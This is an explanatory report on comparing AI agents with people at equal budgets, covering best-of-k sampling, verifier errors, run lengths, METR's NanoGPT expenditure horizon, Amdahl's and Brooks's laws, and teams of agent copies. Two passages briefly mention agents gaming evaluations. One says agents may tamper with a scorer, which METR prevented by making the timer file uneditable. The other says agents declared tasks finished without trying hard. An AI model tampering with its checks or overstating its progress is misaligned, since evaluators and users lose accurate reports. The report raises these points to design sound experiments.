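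More copies can make the user worse off. For example, a user might have 50 easy tasks, where each attempt has an even chance of being correct and no wrong attempt passes the check, and 50 hard tasks, where every attempt is wrong but 5% pass the check anyway. With ten copies per task, the user gets about 50 correct results and 20 wrong ones. With a hundred, the user still gets about 50 correct results but also about 50 wrong ones. When Stroebl and colleagues penalized wrong results, the best number of attempts was often below ten.

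*Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) later found the same weakness when it compared automatic marking, which checks the final answer, with human marking of the whole solution. The automatic scores were too high however many solutions the model produced, and false positives were more common on harder problems.

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) reports that a stronger model's wrong outputs are more likely to pass a fixed check. This finding and the one about weaker models can both be true. Suppose a weak model gives 50 right and 50 wrong answers, and 10 of the wrong ones pass. A strong model gives 90 right and 10 wrong, and 4 of the wrong ones pass. The strong model's mistakes are twice as likely to pass, but they make up only 4% of its accepted answers, compared with 17% for the weak model. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* recommends remeasuring a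 verifier's error rate whenever the model changes. Adding more AI judges may not help, because judges that miss the same errors can make a wrong answer more likely to pass.

### When a person has to read the results

A person who reads every result may catch what a test misses, but the reading takes working time. At 20 minutes each, the twenty programs in the engineer's example would take 6 hours and 40 minutes to read, or 83% of the eight hours the engineer had for writing one. The reader also needs to understand fast code for graphics processors, and someone with that knowledge might have been able to write the program.

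The reading also delays the result. If the copies work for eight hours and one person then reads all their programs, the user has an answer after 14 hours and 40 minutes. To fit both the work and the reading into eight hours, the copies would have to stop after 80 minutes. Splitting the programs among four readers would let the copies run for 6 hours and 20 minutes, but the reading would still take the same number of person-hours.

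A reader who needs only an acceptable program can stop at the first one. If each program has a 10% chance of being acceptable, the reader will read about nine of the twenty on average, which takes just under three hours. Finding the best program means reading all twenty, unless a quicker test rules some out first. Timing the programs could identify the three fastest, leaving an hour of reading, though noisy timings may exclude the best one. Each additional copy adds up to 20 minutes of reading, but the twentieth raises the chance that any program is acceptable by only 1.4 percentage points.

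### Whether the person had the same scorer

A scorer also helps during the work, because a contestant who can time each version knows which changes to keep. The result of a comparison therefore depends on whether the person could use the same scorer, and how often.

In the NanoGPT speedrun, people and METR's agents had the same target, but the agents could score their versions as often as they liked, with continuous access to 32 graphics processors. The two leading human contributors METR interviewed had worked mostly on a single processor. One described trying about 30 ideas over three days for one record, far fewer than GPT-5.5's 650 versions. The contributors may have made better choices, and one said that ideas limited progress more than compute did, but the agents had far more chances to benefit from a lucky score. An agent may also try to tamper with the scorer, so METR kept the timer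 in a file that its agents could not edit.

An experimenter can limit the number of tests, but has to decide whether the limit applies to each worker or each side. With 50 tests per worker, the engineer gets 50 readings and the twenty copies together get 1,000. If all the versions were equally fast and the timing error had a standard deviation of 2, the engineer's highest reading would be too high by about 4.5 on average, and the copies' by about 6.5. With 50 tests per side, each copy would get two or three, which would remove much of the benefit of running twenty.

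The experimenter can instead let each side test freely but accept only one final program from each, chosen before the deadline, and then time both programs again. The AI side can still use twenty copies, but it must choose the best program using a verifier that a user could also have, and the time spent choosing counts toward its eight hours. If the evaluator uses a hidden score to pick the best of the copies' programs, the engineer should also be able to submit several versions and have the best one count.

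## One long run or many short ones: dividing a fixed total of hours

An experimenter who matches total hours still has to decide how to divide the AI side's share. If the person gets eight person-hours, the AI side gets eight agent-hours, which could be one run of eight hours, eight runs of one hour or sixteen runs of half an hour. In general, T agent-hours can be divided into k runs of T/k hours each. The many-copies rule instead gives each of the k copies the full T hours, for a total of k × T agent-hours. When k is eight, someone could describe either arrangement as "eight AI runs against one person", but the many-copies rule uses eight times as many agent-hours.

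On a hypothetical task with an exact pass-or-fail test, a skilled person passes 60% of the time in eight hours. An AI run passes 20% of the time if it lasts eight hours and 6% if it lasts one hour. If the runs are independent, the best-of-k formula gives the chance that at least one passes.

| Matching rule | AI side | Agent-hours | AI side passes | Person passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run | One run of eight hours | 8 | 20% | 60% |
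| Many copies | Eight runs of eight hours | 64 | 83% | 60% |
| Equal totals | Eight runs of one hour | 8 | 39% | 60% |

The AI comes out ahead only under the many-copies rule, and only with at least five full-length copies. The eight copies also work 64 hours in total, while the person works eight. If the experimenter gave the human side 64 hours too, by hiring eight people whose attempts were independent, at least one would pass 99.9% of the time.

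A fixed total of hours does not determine the elapsed time. Eight one-hour runs in parallel finish in one hour, while the person needs up to eight. A user with more time can start the runs one after another and stop at the first one that passes, which takes 6.5 agent-hours on average.

### How long each run should be

If a run of t hours passes with probability p(t), a total of T hours pays for T/t runs, and the chance that at least one passes is

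1 − (1 − p(t))^(T/t)

The best length depends on how quickly p(t) grows. The table adds three more invented success rates to the example.

| Length of each run | Number of runs | One run passes | At least one passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 16 | 1% | 15% |
| 1 hour | 8 | 6% | 39% |
| 2 hours | 4 | 10% | 34% |
| 4 hours | 2 | 15% | 28% |
| 8 hours | 1 | 20% | 20% |

Half-hour runs do badly because each new run has to read the task and the code again, which here takes most of the half hour. Runs longer than an hour do badly because they make slow progress after the first hour. Of 100 runs, six pass within an hour and another 14 pass during the next seven. A run that is still going after an hour therefore has only about a 2.3% chance of passing in each further hour, compared with 6% for the first hour of a new run, so it is better to stop it and start again.

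Even the best division leaves the AI behind the person in this example, but that result depends on a pass rate that is hard to estimate precisely. If one-hour runs passed 11% of the time instead of 6%, eight of them would match the person. In 50 trial runs, an experimenter would expect three passes at the 6% rate and five or six at the 11% rate, so 50 runs are too few to reliably distinguish the two.

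Other tasks favor long runs. If even the fastest run needs five hours to complete a long proof, one-hour runs never succeed, however many there are. If a run had the same chance of passing in every hour, regardless of what it had done before, dividing the total would make no difference.

### When a fresh start beats more time

In a long run, an agent can use what it has learned, but it can also settle on a poor approach and spend hours refining it. Wang and colleagues ran about a hundred agents on each of 12 tasks and found in November 2026 that extra time hardly helped on one of them, Graph Node Classification. The average score was 52.0 for six-hour runs and 52.7 for 12-hour runs.

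A user with 12 hours of run time could do two six-hour runs instead of one 12-hour run and keep the better result. If the scores of six-hour runs vary as much as those of 12-hour runs, the better of the two runs scores nearly 59 on average. The advantage of splitting shrinks as the total grows, because each extra run adds less to the best score. At the larger total that Wang and colleagues considered, doubling the length of the runs had to raise the average score by about 3.4 points to be worthwhile, but it raised it by only 0.7. They made this comparison on a single task with a fairly small model, Qwen3.8-27B.

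Some stronger models use long runs much better. In the best runs from Prime Intellect's optimiser contest, Claude Fable 5 had closed 41% of the gap to the human record after one day and 82% after 8.7 days. Claude Opus 5 went from 36% after one day to 54% after 2.9 days. Separate one-day runs would have matched Fable 5's long run only if one of them had got twice as far in a day as this run did. Other models stalled early. Muse Spark 1.1 had closed 7% of the gap after one day and only 8% after 3.7 days.

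The value of continuing also depends on whether the agent learns what went wrong. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. Three models each had five attempts at every task, either starting afresh each time or beginning each attempt after the first with a summary of the previous one. The table gives the average percentage of tasks that the three models solved.

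| Feedback | One attempt | Five fresh attempts | Five successive attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tests | 68.2 | 72.3 | 69.3 |
| Tests after each attempt | 67.6 | 82.0 | 87.1 |

Without tests, the model chose its answer from among its fresh attempts, but when it made successive attempts, the last one counted. Revising this way could lower the score, as it did for GPT-5.4, which fell from 75.3% with one attempt to 73.0% after five successive ones. With tests, any attempt that passed counted in both arrangements, and all three models did better building on a failed attempt than starting fresh. The tests came from the benchmark, and a user with a new problem may not have tests as good.

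Wang, Zhu and colleagues compared equal numbers of attempts rather than equal hours. Five fresh attempts can run at the same time, whereas each successive attempt can start only after the previous one ends. A user with a close deadline might therefore prefer fresh attempts even where successive ones solve more tasks.

An agent can also improve its own tools during a long run. The same researchers gave agents 2,000 actions on each of 25 puzzle games from ARC-AGI-3, in which players must work out the rules. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 43.3 out of 100 with a fixed set of tools and instructions, and 77.5 when it could write its own tools, notes and instructions as it played. Both versions kept what they had learned about the game, so the experiment didn't test the effect of restarting. But an agent that started from scratch every hour would lose the tools it had written.

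### What to do when an agent stops early

An agent given eight hours may stop after two. The experimenter can then count the run as eight hours, tell the agent to keep working, or use the remaining six hours for new runs.

Suppose the agent with the 20% success rate always stops after two hours. If the experimenter counts the time allowed, the AI side gets one run and a 20% chance of passing. Counting the time used instead, eight agent-hours allow four runs and a 59% chance, close to the person's 60%. Because the same agent can get either result, a published result should give both the time allowed and the time used.

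In METR's NanoGPT experiment, its software prompted agents to continue because they often declared a task finished without having tried very hard. Prompting an agent to continue keeps the comparison to one run, but it helps only if the agent still has something to improve. Starting again can help an agent that has settled on a wrong answer, provided the user has a test that can detect the error.

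Whatever rule the experimenter chooses for leftover time should apply to the person as well. Someone who has eight hours and finishes in five could spend the other three checking the work or trying a different approach. If the agent gets new runs while the person goes home, the two sides no longer have equal total working time.

### Why people may overtake as the budget grows

The ranking can also change as the budget grows, even under the same matching rule. An agent reads and writes quickly, so it often improves its score before a person has understood the problem. If the agent then runs out of useful ideas while the person keeps finding them, the person's score eventually overtakes the agent's.

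Two benchmarks showed this pattern in models that are long out of date. In *PaperBench* (2025), people overtook o1 after 24 hours. METR describes a similar crossover in *RE-Bench* (2024), a set of AI research tasks. Cunningham and Shetty also cite *RE-Bench* in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (2026) as an example of agents that improve faster than people at first but level off at a worse result.

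A large total of human hours can come from one person who keeps working or from several people who each start afresh. *PaperBench* tracked people's scores as their attempts progressed, but used the best of three people's attempts on each paper. Three people working for 24 hours use 72 person-hours, so a typical person might have overtaken the model later than the published curve suggests, or not at all.

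METR's later work on time horizons included tasks from *RE-Bench*, and people had eight hours for each. A human score for a longer total would have to combine separate attempts, which would make it a best-of-k score. It wouldn't measure what one person would have achieved by continuing for a second day.

### The apple-picking model

Cunningham and Shetty of METR explain the crossing by comparing research to picking apples, where each apple is a possible improvement, such as a change that makes a program faster. A robot picks quickly and cheaply but reaches only the lower branches, while a person picks more slowly but can reach the whole tree.

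Let λ be the share of apples within the agent's reach. Let x_H and x_A be the spending on the person and on the agent, and r_H and r_A the rates at which each finds apples per unit of spending. Then

apples remaining = λ × e^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1 − λ) × e^(−r_H x_H)

The first term covers the low apples, which both the agent and the person can pick, and the second covers the high ones, which only the person can pick. The second term stays the same however much the buyer spends on the agent.

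Suppose the agent can reach 40% of the apples and finds them at a rate of 0.5 per $1,000, while the person's rate is 0.1. The table compares spending the whole budget on the agent with spending it all on the person.

| Budget | Person picks | Agent picks |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 9.5% | 15.7% |
| $2,000 | 18.1% | 25.3% |
| $4,400 | 35.6% | 35.6% |
| $8,800 | 58.5% | 39.5% |

The curves cross at about $4,400. If the buyer spends another $4,400, the person picks another 23% of the apples, but the agent picks only 4% more because the lower branches are almost bare. Two agents can therefore be worth much less than two people even when one agent is worth as much as one person.

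A buyer who can hire both should start with the agent and switch to the person once the next dollar buys equally many apples from either. Cunningham and Shetty show that this happens when spending on the agent reaches

(1 / r_A) × ln[λ(r_A − r_H) / ((1 − λ) r_H)]

In the example, the switching point is about $1,960, long before the two curves cross. A buyer who spends $10,000 in total and switches at that point gets 66% of the apples, compared with 63% from the person alone and 40% from the agent alone.

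The comparison also depends on who has already worked on the tree. Earlier human work thins out high and low apples equally, so it doesn't change how the agent compares with the person. Earlier work by agents removes only low apples, so after one agent has spent $4,400 on this tree, a second agent of the same kind would do worse than the person from the first dollar it spends.

The model assumes that finding one apple doesn't help anyone find the next, although a person can learn where to look. It also treats thinking as the only constraint, but real research may have to wait for scarce computing power. Cunningham and Shetty acknowledge both points and add that a human discovery may bring new improvements within an agent's reach.

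### METR's expenditure horizon

METR set out to estimate the expenditure horizon in the NanoGPT speedrun. This is the budget at which human labour starts to achieve more than the agent for the same money. Measuring it requires plotting what each achieves against the amount spent and finding where the two curves cross.

For the human curve, METR interviewed two prolific contributors to the speedrun, who estimated that they had spent 142 hours on six records that together cut the training time by 9.8%, or about 14 hours for each 1%. METR also had a language model estimate the hours spent on every record from the code and the discussion around it. The model's estimates for the six records were too low, so METR scaled all its estimates up by 58%. This gave about 16 hours for each 1% improvement, or $2,400 at $150 an hour, which METR rounded to $2,500.

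The agents' curves came from METR's six NanoGPT runs of up to $10,000 each. In July 2026, METR put the expenditure horizons of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 at $0 because their apparent gains vanished when it retested them. The other four models' horizons ranged from $600 to $3,300, with GPT-5.5 at $2,300 and Claude Opus 4.8 at the top.

At $3,300, which pays for 22 hours of human work, METR's human rate gives an improvement of about 1.3%, the same as Opus 4.8 achieved for that sum. At $10,000, the human rate gives 4%, while Opus 4.8 ended with about 1.5%. In the spring, Cunningham and Shetty had loosely estimated that agents could match between a week and a month of professional labour on such problems. Opus 4.8 matched about three working days on this one.

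The human rate summarises about 1,650 hours of work by 38 contributors over two years, rather than one person working for hundreds of hours. Each new record started from the last, so when one contributor ran out of ideas, another could take over. A single person given the same number of hours might have slowed down sooner, which would have moved the crossing to a higher total.

The $2,500 figure is also very uncertain. METR left out about 500 hours that one of the two contributors reported spending on thinking and talking about ideas over the year. Spread over that contributor's 18 records, those hours come to about 28 per record, more than the average of 24 that METR counted for the six records. If a 1% improvement costs $10,000 of human labour, the horizon of Opus 4.8 rises to $14,400 and that of GPT-5.5 to $9,400. If it costs $1,000, they fall to $120 and $160, which puts GPT-5.5 ahead.

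Other choices probably made the agents look worse. Experiments accounted for 70% to 90% of most agents' costs, and METR thinks they ran many of them inefficiently, though it doubts that cheaper experiments would have changed the horizons much. The March version of the program also contained some improvements that AI had already made, so fewer easy ones remained. METR had tried starting from a 2024 version, but the models' training data seemed to include later records.

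Neither curve covers a person who works with an agent. METR expects such a pair to do better than either alone if the person uses the agent sensibly. METR's November pilot studied such pairs, but it had no group without AI and no agents working alone, so it can't show where the two curves cross.

### Whether people still overtake newer models

The agents METR tested in July used models that are no longer the strongest. In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported that public models usually match or beat the skilled people METR had tested on its coding and optimisation tasks. On new, harder tasks with checkable answers, the best models had 50% time horizons of up to 27 hours. AI is therefore often ahead now at time budgets where people used to win. Newsroom America reported that AI remains weaker at work that calls for judgement than at coding.

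An agent that leads at every budget in an experiment may still fall behind at larger budgets. In the apple-picking example, raising the agent's reach from 40% to 90% of the tree moves the crossing from $4,400 to about $23,000. If the experiment ended at $10,000, the agent would be far ahead, with 89% of the apples against the person's 63%. The curves in this model eventually cross as long as some apples stay out of the agent's reach.

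Fable 5's 8.7-day run doesn't settle the matter either. The agent left 18% of the gap to the human record open, but that record was a fixed target, not the result of a person working for the same 8.7 days. An agent can fall short of the record and still do better than anyone given the same amount of time. The run suggests that the strongest agents now keep improving for days on some problems, so any crossing on those problems probably comes later than it did for the models of 2024 and 2025.

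Experimenters would have to give people and current agents the same large budgets and record both curves to find out whether they cross at all. If the agents' returns no longer fell faster than people's, the curves might never cross, and the expenditure horizon would be undefined. METR suggests researchers could then measure agents as they now measure people, by the cost of each 1% improvement.

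## Dividing one task among copies

In best-of-k, every copy attempts the whole task and the user keeps only one result. Copies can also share a task, either by doing different parts of it or by using each other's findings. For example, one copy could find the slow functions in the engineer's program, several others could each rewrite one, and another could combine the new versions.

The time this saves depends on the task's *total work*, which is the sum of the hours all its steps take, and its *critical path*, which is the longest chain of steps that must be done in order. The critical path sets the shortest possible elapsed time. Suppose the engineer spends an hour finding six slow functions, an hour rewriting each of them, and an hour combining and testing the new versions, for a total of eight hours. Six copies could rewrite the functions at the same time, but only after the functions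 have been found, and testing can't start until all six rewrites are finished. The critical path is therefore three hours, and adding a seventh copy wouldn't shorten it.

### Amdahl's law

If the copies could divide the six hours of rewriting into pieces of any size, each extra copy would save some time, though less than the one before. *Amdahl's law*, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the speed-up. If a share p of the work can be divided and n copies split it evenly, they finish

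1 / ((1 − p) + p / n)

times as fast as one copy. In the example, p is 0.75 and the elapsed time is 2 + 6/n hours. The second term shrinks as n grows, but the two serial hours remain, so no number of copies finishes in under two hours.

| Copies | Elapsed time | Speed-up | Agent-hours if every copy runs throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 h | 1.0 | 8 |
| 2 | 5 h | 1.6 | 10 |
| 6 | 3 h | 2.7 | 18 |
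| 20 | 2 h 18 min | 3.5 | 46 |
| 100 | 2 h 4 min | 3.9 | 206 |

Going from 20 copies to 100 saves only 14 minutes but uses 160 more agent-hours if the copies keep running while they wait for the serial steps. A user who starts each copy only when there is work for it needs eight agent-hours in every row, so a comparison at equal total agent-hours should state whether waiting time counts.

Amdahl's law assumes a fixed amount of work. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), which models work that people do with AI agents, contrasts it with Gustafson's law, which fixes the time and lets the amount of work grow. In eight hours, twenty copies could do the two hours of serial work and 120 hours of divisible work, about 15 times what one copy could do. Gustafson's law fits a contest with a deadline and an open-ended score, provided the task contains that much useful work, which a program with six slow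 functions does not. *The Novelty Bottleneck* also treats the thinking that only a person can do as serial. If a person's decisions take up a quarter of a job, agents can make it at most four times as fast.

*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) tested Amdahl's law on teams of one to five copies. Each job consisted of twenty programming subtasks, assigned to the copies in advance. When 18 of the subtasks were independent, speed-ups were typically about 2.2, well below the law's limit, which is 3.6 for five copies. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash accounted for most of this shortfall, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 came close to the limit. When 16 of the subtasks depended on one another, the limit for five copies was only 1.2, and teams gained almost no speed.

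### Brooks's argument and copies of a model

Amdahl's law leaves out the extra work that dividing a task creates. Frederick Brooks, who had managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, made this work central to *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975). He argued that people and months are interchangeable only when workers can divide a task without talking to each other. New people need training, which takes time from those who already know the project. People also have to communicate, and a group of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs who may need to talk, which is 3 pairs for three people, 45 for ten and 4,950 for a hundred. Some steps can't be divided at all, just as a pregnancy takes nine months however many women are assigned to it. Brooks concluded that adding people to a late software project makes it later.

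For example, suppose three engineers have 12 person-weeks of work left and would finish in four weeks. Their manager hires three more. For two weeks the newcomers produce nothing and take up half the original engineers' time, so the team completes three person-weeks of work instead of six. The six people then have nine person-weeks left, which would take a week and a half if they lost no time to coordination. But if they spend a third of their time on extra communication, it takes two and a quarter weeks, and the project finishes after four and a quarter weeks.

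Brooks's point about training applies much less to copies. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) notes that new copies can start with identical weights and an identical *context*, the text a model can read as it works. They can also share code and experiment records without years of education. If the first agent has spent an hour reading the engineer's program, the user can give the others its notes or its whole context.

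The saving is smaller if each copy starts with only a short instruction, because the copies' training covers the programming language but not this particular program. *SquidAgent* (2026) gives this as one reason teams of agents can be slower than a single agent. A single agent explores a task once and retains what it finds, while parallel agents must each rediscover the same conventions, assumptions and earlier decisions. Even copies that start from the same context soon make different decisions, which they then have to share with each other.

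Copies communicate faster than people, but the amount of communication still grows with the size of the team. An agent can write a page in seconds, and with a shared message board it doesn't have to write to each colleague separately, but the others still have to read what it posts. If each of a hundred agents posts once and reads everyone else's post, they read 9,900 posts in total. If they work in ten separate teams of ten and read only their own team's posts, the total is 900.

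Indivisible steps limit copies as much as they limit people. Trammell points out that experiments have *serial depth*, because many computations have to wait for earlier ones. More computers allow more experiments at once without shortening any of them. This constraint can matter more when AI agents work faster. If the engineer spends seven of the eight hours thinking and writing and one hour waiting for test results, waiting takes up an eighth of the time. An agent that thinks and writes ten times as fast still waits an hour, which is 59% of its 1.7-hour total.

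### When nine copies count as three

Economists who study research often fold all these losses into one number. If one researcher makes progress at a rate of 1, they assume that L researchers working in parallel make progress at a rate of

L^λ

where λ (lambda) usually lies between 0 and 1. At λ = 1 nothing is lost, and at λ = 0 extra researchers add nothing. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) uses the field's usual name for the loss, "stepping on toes".

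With λ at 0.5, nine copies progress three times as fast as one. Over eight hours they use 72 agent-hours and get as far as one copy would in 24 hours. If the nine copies instead split a total of eight agent-hours, each works for 53 minutes, and they get only as far as one copy would in 2 hours and 40 minutes.

| λ | Doubling the copies multiplies progress by | Nine copies count as | A hundred copies count as |
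|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 4.0 |
| 0.4 | 1.3 | 2.4 | 6.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 3.0 | 10.0 |
| 0.7 | 1.6 | 4.7 | 25.1 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 9.0 | 100.0 |

The same exponent makes speed more valuable than extra copies. Forethought considers AI systems that replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, for 900 times the labour. If λ is 0.5 and applies only to the number of copies, the 30 copies count as about 5.5, and multiplying by their speed gives about 164. A single copy running 900 times as fast would count as 900.

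The evidence for any particular λ is weak. *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge* (Sequeira and Neves, 2020) statistically combined existing estimates because they varied so much that the size of the effect was hard to judge. *GATE* (2025), a model of the economic effects of AI automation, uses 0.4 for software research in one calculation and 0.14 in another. Nine copies would count as 2.4 copies with a λ of 0.4, and as less than 1.4 with a λ of 0.14.

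λ is hard to isolate in historical data. When a field hires more researchers and progress doesn't speed up to match, the researchers may be duplicating each other's work, or the remaining improvements may be harder to find. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) estimates the overall returns to research, which combine both effects. Its figure for computer chess is 0.825, and its 90% range for the sample efficiency of reinforcement learning runs from about 0.5 to 3.7. Even an exact figure would not determine λ, because overall returns are λ divided by a measure of how quickly improvements get harder to find. Returns of 1.25, for example, could come from 0.4 divided by 0.32 or from 0.8 divided by 0.64.

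The exponent λ probably also changes with the number of workers. If λ were 0.4 at every team size, a thousand researchers would equal a hundred who work 2.5 times as fast, which is believable, but they would also equal one researcher who works 16 times as fast, which is much less believable.

### The slow-corporation thought experiment

Researchers disagree about how to apply λ to very large numbers of AI researchers, for which there are no data. Greenblatt and Lifland's *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* addresses this by imagining less labour instead of more. Its NormalCorp resembles a future AI company, with 4,000 researchers and engineers working for a year. SlowCorp has the same total computing power but only 800 people, none better than today's median researcher, and one week to use it all. AutomatedCorp has 200,000 researchers, all as good as the world's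 best, and 50 years. It represents a company whose AI researchers work 50 times as fast as people.

Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp achieves. If reducing labour hurts that much, they argue, increasing it by a similar factor should help about as much. They estimate that AutomatedCorp would make algorithmic progress about 20 times as fast as NormalCorp. Someone who expects little benefit from AutomatedCorp would have to explain why today's combination of labour and computing power happens to be the point where more labour stops helping.

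The AutomatedCorp thought experiment allows for crowding, with headcounts roughly equivalent to a λ of 0.7 between 800 and 4,000 people and 0.3 between 4,000 and 200,000. The fivefold increase in the first range therefore counts as a 3.1-fold increase, and the 50-fold increase in the second counts as only 3.2-fold. Most of AutomatedCorp's assumed advantage is therefore in speed and quality, and the thought experiment gives little reason to expect much from copies that work no faster than people.

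The comparison also depends on an intuition about a company that nobody has observed. A company given only a week would be slowed by start-up costs and by methods designed for year-long projects. Greenblatt and Lifland acknowledge the start-up costs and suggest giving SlowCorp two weeks. A company that had always worked under such limits might have developed methods to suit them, so SlowCorp's imagined failure may partly result from having to adapt suddenly.

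Trammell objects to using any constant λ, because any value above zero implies that enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast. At λ = 0.3, about five quadrillion researchers could do one researcher's year of work in ten minutes. His counterexample is a robot factory, whose productivity won't double in ten minutes however many engineers arrive, because they must find, build and test improvements, probably over several rounds. He proposes that the methods and tools available at a given time limit how many researchers can be useful at once, and that better tools can raise this limit.

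Trammell expects the ease of coordinating copies to raise that ceiling considerably, but only once. Copies also share biases, so he suggests that Einstein and Bohr together might have made faster progress in quantum mechanics than a hundred copies of Einstein. Greenblatt and Lifland assume that AI companies will have fixed this lack of diversity. To measure the ceiling, Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem for a fixed period and recording how far each group gets.

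### Teams of ten and a team of a hundred

Wang and colleagues ran a similar experiment on the 12 tasks for which they also ran a hundred separate agents. Each team had ten agents, which could post and read notes on a shared forum at any time. The teams had no manager and no assigned work, so the agents shared findings more than they divided labour. Each agent had its own workspace and could submit its own solutions, and the team's score was the best submission by any member.

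The table compares agents working separately with agents working in teams of ten. Each agent ran Qwen3.8-27B and worked for 12 hours, so a hundred agents used 1,200 agent-hours either way.

| Task | Best of 10 separate agents | One team of ten, average | Best of 100 separate agents | Best of ten teams of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph Node Classification | 69.1 | 79.0 | 81.5 | 95.1 |
| Carleson Formalization | 12.2 | 23.2 | 19.0 | 54.8 |
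| KDA Chunk Forward | 11.2 | 13.1 | 11.8 | 16.5 |
| Borden Source Inversion | 79.9 | 76.5 | 89.3 | 109.0 |
| Ad Placement Optimization | 74.5 | 74.3 | 77.3 | 77.8 |
| Kimi-Linear Decode | 1.77 | 1.33 | 2.36 | 2.16 |

A single team of ten beat the best of ten separate agents on 8 of the 12 tasks. Ten teams beat the best of a hundred separate agents on 10 tasks. The largest gain was on Carleson Formalization, where the best team closed 55% of the gaps in the proof, almost three times as many as the best separate agent. Teams did worse on Kimi-Linear Decode, where nearly every attempt failed and the agents had little to share.

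Agents shared their work in forum posts, where they reported what they had tried and the score it reached, with short tags such as WIN and FAIL. A discovery by one agent could then become the starting point for the rest. In one run, six of eight teammates resubmitted another agent's new best solution within ten minutes.

On Graph Node Classification, teams of two agents scored 57.4 on average after six hours, no better than the 57.6 scored by the better of two separate agents.

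### Why many small teams did best

The formula for the expected best of several runs, μ + σ × a_N, explains much of the result if each team counts as one run. On Graph Node Classification, teams of ten had a mean of 79.0 and a standard deviation of 8.5, while separate agents had a mean of 52.1 and a standard deviation of 11.8. The formula predicts 79.0 + 8.5 × 1.54 = 92.1 for the best of ten teams and 81.7 for the best of a hundred separate agents.

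Having fewer results to choose from is a relatively small disadvantage for the teams, because a_N grows slowly. If results from separate agents and teams had the same spread, a team's mean would need to be only 0.97 standard deviations above an agent's to offset this disadvantage. The actual difference was 2.3 standard deviations. On nine of the 12 tasks, the formula correctly predicted whether teams would win.

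One team of a hundred produces a single result, so it gains nothing from selection and wins only if its mean is high enough to compensate. Wang and colleagues ran such teams on four tasks, and ten teams of ten scored 8% to 30% higher on all four. On two of the tasks, the team of a hundred did worse than the best of a hundred separate agents. Agents in a large team spread good solutions by copying one another, but this also means they tend to settle on a single approach and stop exploring others.

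On all four tasks, a team of 100 agents scored lower than a team of 64. No positive λ can produce this drop, because L^λ rises with L. The evidence is thin, however, because each size had only two runs per task, except for one task that had a single run with 100 agents. The forum's index also showed these large teams only the newest and unread posts, so a better forum might have helped. Ten is not always the best size either, since both teams of 50 on Graph Node Classification scored the maximum of 100.

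The estimates for ten teams are also less certain than those for one, because each task had only ten or eleven team runs.

A stronger model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, gained less from teams. Sharing adds little where a single agent already scores high and consistently. Across eight tasks, teams beat separate agents at every budget on three and matched them on three more. On Carleson Formalization, separate agents led by about one point throughout.

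Teams and single agents can also be compared at equal cost. A team of ten Qwen agents cost about as much as one or two agents using the stronger GPT-5.6-sol. On Carleson Formalization, one GPT-5.6-sol agent beat one Qwen team. But for the price of five GPT-5.6-sol agents, eight Qwen teams reached 52.0, while the best of the five agents reached 47.9. At that price, the teams won on four of eight tasks. None of these comparisons included people, whereas Anthropic's experiment with nine cooperating copies did.

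### Whether a manager helps

Wang and colleagues also replaced the forum with a manager, an agent that assigned work to the others and collected their reports. On the three tasks with reported results, the managed teams did worse than both forum teams and separate agents at every budget. On Borden Source Inversion, the best of ten managed teams scored 68.4, below an average forum team's 76.5. Workers had to wait for the manager and could learn about each other's findings only through it.

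Mieczkowski and colleagues found that teams of agents were faster when the researchers assigned the subtasks in advance. The median speed-up over a single agent was 1.36 with assigned subtasks, but 0.88 when the agents discussed and chose their own, so the typical self-organised team was slower than one agent. The self-organised teams sent more messages and had more rounds in which agents talked but finished nothing. However, they coped better with slow members, because a fast agent could take over unfinished work.

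The kind of task probably explains the difference. Mieczkowski and colleagues knew all twenty subtasks and their dependencies before the work began, so they could divide it well without any effort from the agents. In Wang and colleagues' tasks, the best next experiment depended on what others had just discovered, so the manager had to work out the division as it went. The engineer's program is somewhere in between. An agent can list the slow functions after an hour, but a discovery about one may change what is worth doing to the others.

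### Tasks that resist division

When each step depends on the last, adding agents can fail to save time and also lower the score. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with four kinds of team on six benchmarks, giving each the same tools, instructions and total compute. On financial analysis, which divides easily, teams with a central coordinator scored 80.8% higher than a single agent. On a game-planning benchmark, where each move limits the next, all four kinds of team scored 39% to 70% lower than a single agent.

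Amdahl's law doesn't predict such losses, because it assumes that extra workers at worst do nothing. In this experiment the agents shared a fixed amount of compute, so adding agents left each one with less for its own thinking, and the team used some of the total on messages. A single agent also has the whole history of its work in context, while team members receive summaries that may omit something important.

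Kim and colleagues also found that teams tended to do worse than one agent on tasks where the single agent already scored above about 45%. This resembles the smaller gains from teams with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The 45% threshold is only a rough guide, because it comes from models available in 2025 and the statistical model behind it explains about 37% of the variation in performance.

If the budget is not fixed, the loss appears as higher token use instead. On the jobs with many dependent subtasks, Mieczkowski and colleagues found that teams with preassigned work were on average 1.13 times as fast as a single agent but used 5.83 times as many tokens. A comparison based only on elapsed time would slightly favor the team and leave out its much higher use of inference compute.

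### Conflicts when copies merge their work

Agents that divide a program among themselves also have to combine their parts. In Mieczkowski and colleagues' self-organised teams, two agents sometimes edited the same file at the same time, and one silently erased the other's work. Agents also rewrote files that a teammate had finished, or began a subtask before the work it depended on was ready. These teams failed a median of 19 tests, compared with 4 when the researchers had assigned the work.

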